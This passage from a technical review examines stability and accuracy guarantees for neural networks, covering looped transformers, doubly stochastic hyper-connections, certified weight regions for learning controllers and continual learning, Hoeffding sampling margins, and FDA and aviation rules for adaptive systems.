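All the fixed points that Buehlmaier found were locally stable when measured, but the usual norm bounds were too large to certify their stability. He suggests that a certificate would need a distance measure adapted to each network, such as a Lyapunov function provides. The measured spectral radius also does not certify a range of weights, because it does not show how far the weights could move before the fixed point became unstable.

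He also trained a loop on a copying task. A symbol appears at the start of a sequence, and the network has to repeat it at the end. Each token can attend only to itself and its immediate predecessor, so the symbol moves one position per loop. With a gap of six positions, the symbol takes seven loops to arrive, and training always used eight.

| Loops at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | chance (about 7%) |
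| 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 12 or more | chance |

The state eventually settled, and training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering its spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72. But the network now gave the right answer only while the state was still changing, so convergence did not help a user who ran more loops.

Training with a random number of loops between 7 and 16 widened the window, so that accuracy was high across that range and fell outside it. Parcae also trains with a random number of loops, so it may not have such a narrow window.

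A further experiment shows that stable training does not imply bounded activations. Without the constraint, high learning rates pushed entries of $\bar A$ above 1 and the state exploded, but the final normalization rescaled it, so the explosion did not show up in the training loss.

These experiments are very small. The trained networks represented each token with at most 32 numbers, many results come from a single run, and everything ran on a laptop. The variant also normalizes differently from Parcae and leaves out some of Parcae's parts. The boundedness proof holds at any size, but nobody has tested whether the measured behaviour carries over to a model with a billion parameters.

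### Convergence claims for other looped models

Other looped models constrain the retained part of the state, but their papers claim more than this proves. *CART* (Capps, 2026) multiplies the old state by learned factors between 0 and 1 and adds the output of the transformer layers. Capps writes that the factors, together with the scaling of that output, guarantee convergence to a fixed point. But the update does not limit how strongly the output responds to the state, and the loop that jumps between 1.03 and −1.03 has the same form and never converges. In his experiments, running more loops than in training worsened results on all three benchmarks tested.

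Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, apply Parcae's constraint to a world model, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions. They claim "provably stable state transitions" for predictions of any length, but elsewhere say more precisely that the linear retention component is contractive. To predict many steps ahead, the model uses each prediction as input for the next. This outer loop also passes through layers that the constraint does not cover, so the constraint does not limit how fast prediction errors grow.

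Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, study a looped transformer that solves puzzles and stops when its state hardly changes. They prove that the state stays bounded. They also prove that it converges if the Lipschitz constant of the layers, multiplied by the fraction of the state carried into the next loop, is below 1. They acknowledge that trained networks need not meet this condition, and they saw the state oscillate on some inputs.

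Their remedy is damping, which moves the state only a fraction η of the way to its new value. In the jumping example, η = 0.5 changes the update to 0.75h − tanh(h). Its slope lies between −0.25 and 0.75, so the loop converges to 0 from every starting state. More generally, a small enough η makes the loop converge near a fixed point whenever every eigenvalue of the undamped update's derivative there has a real part below 1. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) uses the same result, which applies only to starting states close to the fixed point. Damping cannot make the version with the plus sign settle at 0, because its undamped slope there is 2.5, which is above 1.

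Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, tested the published Sudoku model of Movahedi and colleagues on 1,000 puzzles. The model solved 89 per cent of them but never stopped at a fixed point. One more update would typically have changed the state by about 3 per cent of its size. If a loop contracts at rate α, a step of size r guarantees a fixed point within r/(1 − α). Without contraction, a small step gives no such guarantee, because the state may be moving slowly.

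Their own model stores a probability for each possible digit in each cell. The update always returns valid probabilities, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every setting of the weights. This class guarantee covers only the existence of a fixed point. Training has to make the loop reach the right one, and on a few puzzles it settled on a wrong grid. Together, the two models show that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

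Strong contraction creates another problem if the input serves only as the starting state. A contracting loop converges to the same fixed point from any starting state, so the fixed point cannot depend on the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes this failure in a loop that reaches its fixed point easily. Parcae and Movahedi's model avoid it by supplying the encoded input again at every iteration.

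### Constrained residual connections

Ordinary residual connections carry a single vector from layer to layer. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel ones, called streams, and let the network mix them:

$$x_{l+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}}_l\,x_l + (H^{\mathrm{post}}_l)^\top F(H^{\mathrm{pre}}_l\,x_l).$$

Here $x_l$ contains the streams at layer $l$, $F$ is the attention or feedforward layer, and the three matrices $H$ control how the streams mix, what enters $F$ and how its output returns to the streams. Mixing improves accuracy, but each layer multiplies the streams by its own matrix $H^{\mathrm{res}}$. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of these matrices could amplify a signal almost 3,000 times. The training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

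Xie and colleagues, who work at the AI company DeepSeek, restrict $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ to doubly stochastic matrices. These have no negative entries, and every row and column adds up to 1, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.64 \\ 0.64 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A doubly stochastic matrix has operator norm 1, and any product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic. The direct path through the network therefore cannot amplify a signal, regardless of the number of layers.

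The method computes the matrix by starting with positive numbers and alternately rescaling the rows and columns until their sums are close to 1. It stops after 20 rounds, so the result is approximate. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest measured gain through all the layers was about 1.6. An excess of 1 per cent per layer would compound to that gain after 47 layers. Training was stable, the final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections, and the method added 6.7 per cent to the training time.

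Later designs make the matrices exactly doubly stochastic. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the error left after finitely many rounds can accumulate across layers, and that double stochasticity limits what the network can represent. One alternative, mHC-lite, takes a weighted average of all the permutation matrices, of which there are 24 for four streams but 40,320 for eight. *KromHC* (2026) needs far fewer parameters because it builds a large matrix from smaller doubly stochastic ones. If the small ones are 2-by-2, eight streams need three free numbers, whereas a general doubly stochastic matrix of that size has 49. *go-mHC* (2026) criticizes KromHC for not covering all doubly stochastic matrices and proposes a direct parameterization based on orthostochastic matrices. In the basic form, their entries are the squares of an orthogonal matrix's entries. Squaring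 the entries of the rotation that the Cayley transform produced earlier gives the matrix above.

All these constraints apply to $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ and leave the weights inside F free. *cmHC* (2026) repeats the argument that a norm of at most 1 prevents amplification, which is correct only for the mixing. One can still prove that activations are bounded across the whole network, much as Buehlmaier does for loops. F normalizes its input, so its output never exceeds some bound B. With four streams, the entries of $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ are below 2, so each layer adds at most 4B. After L layers, the signal has grown by at most 4BL if the mixing matrices are exactly doubly stochastic.

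The theorem does not guarantee robustness to input changes, even for the mixing alone, because $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ itself depends on the input. Suppose two streams have values close to (10, 0), and a slight change in the input switches the matrix from nearly the identity to nearly a swap. The output then changes from about (10, 0) to about (0, 10). Neither output is larger than its input, as the theorem guarantees, but the two outputs are about 14 apart even though the inputs were nearly equal.

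A guarantee for the whole network needs a Lipschitz bound for every block. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a theorem of this kind for replacing a transformer's blocks with simpler ones. If each of 24 replacements introduces an error of 0.01 and every block is 1-Lipschitz, the total error is at most 0.24. If the blocks have Lipschitz constants of 1.5, the bound rises to about 337. *BlockCert* states that nobody can currently prove the 1-Lipschitz property for all the blocks of a real transformer, so its theorem assumes it. The error figures come from measurements on sample prompts.

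## Keeping the certificate when the weights change

Engineers often retrain a network after deployment, and some controllers learn while they run. Proving a new point guarantee after every training step is usually too slow. With a region guarantee, the engineer computes a certified region around the current weights, lets training continue inside it, and computes a new region only when the weights reach the edge.

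### Learning inside a stable region

*A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000), a dissertation at Colorado State University, applies this method to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller may become unstable while it learns, which is unacceptable on a real machine. Kretchmar therefore keeps a conventional controller that already stabilizes the plant and adds the network's output to its commands. The network's output weights start small, so the loop is normally stable at the start.

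His simplest test system is a position x that should follow a target. The plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the conventional controller removes a tenth of the error e at each step. With one hidden neuron, no bias and a fixed target, the error obeys

$$e(t+1) = 0.9\,e(t) - v\tanh(w\,e(t)).$$

Since tanh(z)/z lies between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the error by a number between 0.9 and 0.9 − vw. The loop is therefore stable when −0.1 < vw < 1.9. The error shrinks at every step for any such pair of weights, so the weights may also change during the run, as long as vw stays inside this range and away from its limits.

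Larger networks have no such simple formula. Kretchmar treats each neuron as an unknown gain between 0 and 1, and each weight as a parameter that may deviate from its current value by a certain percentage. The structured singular value, μ, then tests whether the loop tolerates all these deviations together. His algorithm alternates between analysis and learning:

1. Give each weight a range proportional to its size. Widen all the ranges by a common factor while the test passes, or narrow them while it fails, until the factor is within about 5 per cent of the largest one that passes.
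2. Train the network until a step would take some weight out of its range, and discard that step.
3. Compute new ranges around the current weights and continue.

In the one-neuron example, suppose that training increases both weights together.

| Current w and v | Largest permitted change | Certified range for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 118% | −0.09 to 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 38% | 0.62 to 1.38 |
| 1.3 | 6% | 1.22 to 1.38 |

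Training can eventually move a weight past the edge of a box. For example, the pair w = 4, v = 0.4 is stable although it lies outside all three boxes, and training could reach it through a series of further boxes. The boxes shrink to nothing only at the true limit, where vw = 1.9. Kretchmar points out that until then, the shape of the boxes affects how many analyses the program needs but not what the network learns.

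Changing boxes during a run needs the same care as switching between certified networks, because the error can grow temporarily at each change if the boxes rely on different Lyapunov functions. The last box still guarantees convergence once the weights stay inside it, but this guarantee never takes effect if the controller keeps changing boxes forever. The example avoids this problem because the size of the error is a Lyapunov function for every box.

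### What the experiments found

On the positioning task, Kretchmar trained a network with three hidden neurons for 4,000 steps. Over a ten-second test, the network reduced the sum of squared errors from 33.20 to 11.73. He had chosen a weak conventional controller to leave room for improvement. A controller that corrected the whole error at each step would have been optimal without a network. The result therefore shows that learning can work under these restrictions, but not that the network beats a well-tuned controller.

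He also trained a network with one hidden neuron so that he could follow its weights through the boxes. Training used five boxes and ended well inside the stable region. The analysis took computing time, but it did not keep the network from any weights that learning would have chosen. His other test systems were a mass on a spring with friction, a distillation column with several interacting inputs and outputs, and a heating coil in a building.

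The commercial μ software that Kretchmar used assumes that the uncertain parts are linear and constant over time, but the neurons are nonlinear and the weights change. He acknowledges that the test therefore doesn't strictly guarantee stability, though he found it a good indicator. The spring that is stable at every fixed stiffness but not when the stiffness jumps shows why the assumption of constancy matters. A second tool, based on integral quadratic constraints, gives a strict proof if the weights change slowly enough, but it was slower and existed only as unsupported test software.

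### Steering away from the boundary

The analysis must be repeated more often when training moves along the edge of the stable region. In the one-neuron example, doubling w and halving v leaves their product unchanged. Making this change during training takes three boxes if the product is 1, but twelve if it is 1.69, because each box then allows a change of only 6 per cent.

Knight (2008), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, adds a bias to each training step that points away from the boundary of the provably stable settings. Knight computes this direction using information from the stability analysis. The bias reduced the number of stability analyses. Knight applied the algorithm to a recurrent network controlling a simulated system of masses, springs and dampers.

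The bias may keep training from reaching the best weights if they lie near the boundary. The boundary also depends on the test, so a conservative test keeps training away from some weights that are stable. Knight reduces this problem by using less conservative tests for recurrent networks.

Knight contrasts monitoring every update with proving that a particular learning algorithm is stable. Monitoring takes more computation, but it works with any learning algorithm.

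### Regions that preserve accuracy

A classifier retrained on a new task often loses accuracy on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses certified regions of weights to limit this loss.

They choose a measure of failure φ, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and set a limit δ on its average. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current setting θ and satisfies

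$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \theta'\in T.$$

The average is over the inputs x and labels y of the old task. With δ = 0.1, every network in T gets at least 90 per cent of the old task right. The definition does not depend on the new data or the training method, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chose the new data. A set containing only θ also satisfies the definition but allows no learning, so the aim is to find the largest possible T.

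Searching over sets of every shape is intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict T to a box, with ends α, and replace the true average with an average over N examples. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound $\varphi_{\text{IBP}}$ on each example's failure measure over the whole box. The search then uses the function

$$L(\alpha,\lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \varphi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i)\Big), \qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

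where |T| is the size of the box and λ is a price for breaking the limit. The algorithm is primal-dual, which means that it alternates between two kinds of step. The primal step moves the ends of the box to increase L. The dual step raises λ when the average bound exceeds δ and lowers it when there is room to spare. A high price makes the box shrink, and a low price lets it grow.

Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct label instead. The search may also stop at a box that slightly breaks the limit. A separate IBP calculation then provides the certificate by bounding the actual accuracy over the finished box.

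### Projecting an update

Suppose a classifier has weights (1, 1) and one old example has input (1, 3). The example's score is 4, and the answer is right unless the score becomes negative. If the weights can vary by up to r₁ and r₂, the lowest possible score is 4 − r₁ − 3r₂. The largest box of weights that keeps the score at zero or above has r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 2/3.

If training on new data produced the weights (−2, 0.5), the old example's score would be −0.5. Projection moves each weight outside its interval to the nearest endpoint, which gives (−1, 0.5) and a score of 0.5. Projection works with any training method and needs no new proof.

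A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. If the new task requires a second weight of 0.1, the box above rules it out, while the smaller box with r₁ = r₂ = 1 allows it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. The boxes that left the most useful room for a second task appeared early in the search. Later, the search widened the intervals of unimportant weights and nearly froze some weights that the second task needed. Their program therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them when it trains on the new task.

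With several tasks, the program computes a box for each one and takes the intersection. If one task allows a weight between 0 and 2 and the next allows 1.5 to 3, only 1.5 to 2 remains. Every setting in the intersection meets the limits for all the tasks, but adding tasks can only shrink the range of weights available for learning. If the designer has kept some old examples, the program can instead compute a new box for the old tasks around the current weights, much as Kretchmar does at the edge of a box. Kretchmar needs no old examples because his analysis uses a model of the plant.

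### InterContiNet

InterContiNet, an earlier algorithm from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022), also keeps the weights in boxes. It places the box for each new task inside the box for the previous one. Finding where regions of arbitrary shape overlap is NP-hard, but finding where boxes overlap only requires comparing their end points.

InterContiNet bounds the loss over a box by combining the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible scores for all the others. Later training stays inside the box, so the loss on the old task cannot exceed this bound.

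InterContiNet starts with a large box and shrinks it until it meets an accuracy threshold, whereas the 2025 method tries to find the largest acceptable box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's intervals often collapse, which leaves almost no room for learning. They also found it numerically unstable and note that its original experiments used learning rates from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$. Both methods rely on IBP, whose bounds are loose in deep networks. Intervals in early layers widen the final bounds most, so a deep network's early layers may end up effectively frozen.

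### Experiments with images and text

Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which the network learns one after another. In the hardest version, the network must recognize any digit it has learned so far, without being told which pair the digit belongs to. Split-CIFAR does the same with classes of small colour photographs.

| Experiment | Weights free to move | Result with certified regions |
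|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | all, in a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | accuracy competitive with uncertified methods on the hardest version, with wider intervals than InterContiNet |
| Split-CIFAR | only the classifier on top of a pretrained image network | better accuracy than the other methods when the task was to tell animals from vehicles, but a certified minimum below their measured accuracy |
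| Hate speech, from one dataset to five others | one linear layer | useful certified minimum on the first dataset, sometimes with lower accuracy on the new one |
| Sentiment of texts, from English to other languages | one linear layer | accuracy often similar to an uncertified method |

In the two text experiments, a language model that never changed converted each text into a vector, and the linear layer classified the vector. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the results as evidence that such guarantees can preserve alignment, meaning that a model keeps behaving as its developers intended. But they certified the accuracy of a small classifier, and the experiments do not show that the method can certify the text a language model writes.

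On the hardest version of Split-MNIST, an ordinary box allowed only 20 per cent accuracy on the second task. The best variant without advance examples of that task reached 39 per cent. When the program had a few examples in advance and froze the 82.5 per cent of weights that mattered least for the task, accuracy rose to 73 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points across runs.

Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, and ordinary training took 16.

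### The sampling margin

The search measures failures on N examples, but the definition concerns the average over all possible examples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference. For a measure between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the average over N independent examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − β. For 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, this is √(4.605/20,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. If IBP certifies that every network in the box gets at least 92 per cent of the examples right, the guarantee for new examples is therefore about 90.5 per cent. The margin grows to 4.8 points with 1,000 examples and 10.7 points with 200, which is the number per old task that the program draws when it recomputes a region from stored data.

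One margin is enough for the infinitely many networks in the box because IBP gives a single number for each example that bounds the failure of every one of them, and the inequality applies to the average of these numbers. Later training can reuse the same examples, as long as the weights stay inside the box.

The box must not depend on the examples used to certify it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the evaluation examples should be held out from training, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute the box. The certificate then still holds for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer extends it to new ones, because the search may have widened the box in directions that happen to be harmless on this sample.

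Suppose 100 unrelated boxes each have a true certified accuracy of 90 per cent. On 1,000 examples, the highest-scoring box will typically score about 92.4 per cent, which overstates its true accuracy by 2.4 points. A gradient search over thousands of interval endpoints can fit the sample even more closely.

The remedy is to search with one set of examples and certify the finished box with another. If the program saves ten boxes and may use any of them, each should have a tenth of the permitted error probability. With 10,000 fresh examples, this split raises the margin only from 1.5 to 1.9 points. The guarantee covers only examples drawn from the original source, so the remedy doesn't help if the old task changes, for example when a hospital begins to treat a different group of patients.

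### Stability and accuracy are separate guarantees

Kretchmar certifies how a loop behaves over time, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify average performance on a task. Neither guarantee implies the other. In the positioning example, any pair of weights with vw between −0.1 and 0 is stable but corrects errors more slowly than the conventional controller alone.

High average accuracy doesn't imply stability. Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.3x(t) + u(t) and a network that should output −x. Suppose it does so everywhere between −1 and 1 except within 0.01 of zero, where it outputs 0. The network is right on 99 per cent of that range, but any small deviation from zero grows by 30 per cent per step until it leaves the faulty zone. The state stays small but almost never settles at zero. If a controller has to be both accurate and stable, the designer can compute a box of weights for each requirement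 and keep the weights in the intersection.

Keeping a network's weights within fixed ranges guarantees its behaviour only if someone has certified that behaviour throughout those ranges. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, train language models while keeping each weight within the interval of values that 4-bit rounding maps to its stored value. They add a term of the form M tanh(v) to each stored value, so ordinary training cannot move the weight outside its interval. Rounding the updated weights again recovers the released file, so an operator can undo an update exactly.

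Liu and colleagues state that the original model's test results do not carry over to the updated one. They took an update whose training had diverged and projected it into the box. Every weight then lay within its interval, but the model's perplexity was about 2.1 million.

### What regulators ask of changing models

In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), together with the Canadian and British regulators, published guiding principles on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use machine learning. Such a plan sets out future changes to a device. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the FDA's guidelines allow planned updates only if the manufacturer can show beforehand that they are safe. A certified box could supply part of that evidence, since it limits the loss of accuracy on the old task before anyone has collected the new data. The manufacturer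 would still have to test whether the updated device works on the new data.

Aviation rules have been harder to reconcile with learning. In the NASA paper *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain that DO-178B, a software standard that has since been replaced, required software in service to behave as it had during verification. The standard gave no explicit guidance for adaptive systems. A controller that learns in flight changes its behaviour by design, so a guarantee over a region of parameters could show at most that every permitted behaviour is stable, not that the behaviour stays as it was when verified.

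Jacklin and colleagues also want proof that learning converges quickly enough to be useful. They warn that when control is good, the commands barely change, so the learning algorithm may start fitting its model to measurement noise. A certified region would keep the loop stable while this happened, but it cannot make the network learn faster, and a damaged aircraft may need useful results within a few seconds.
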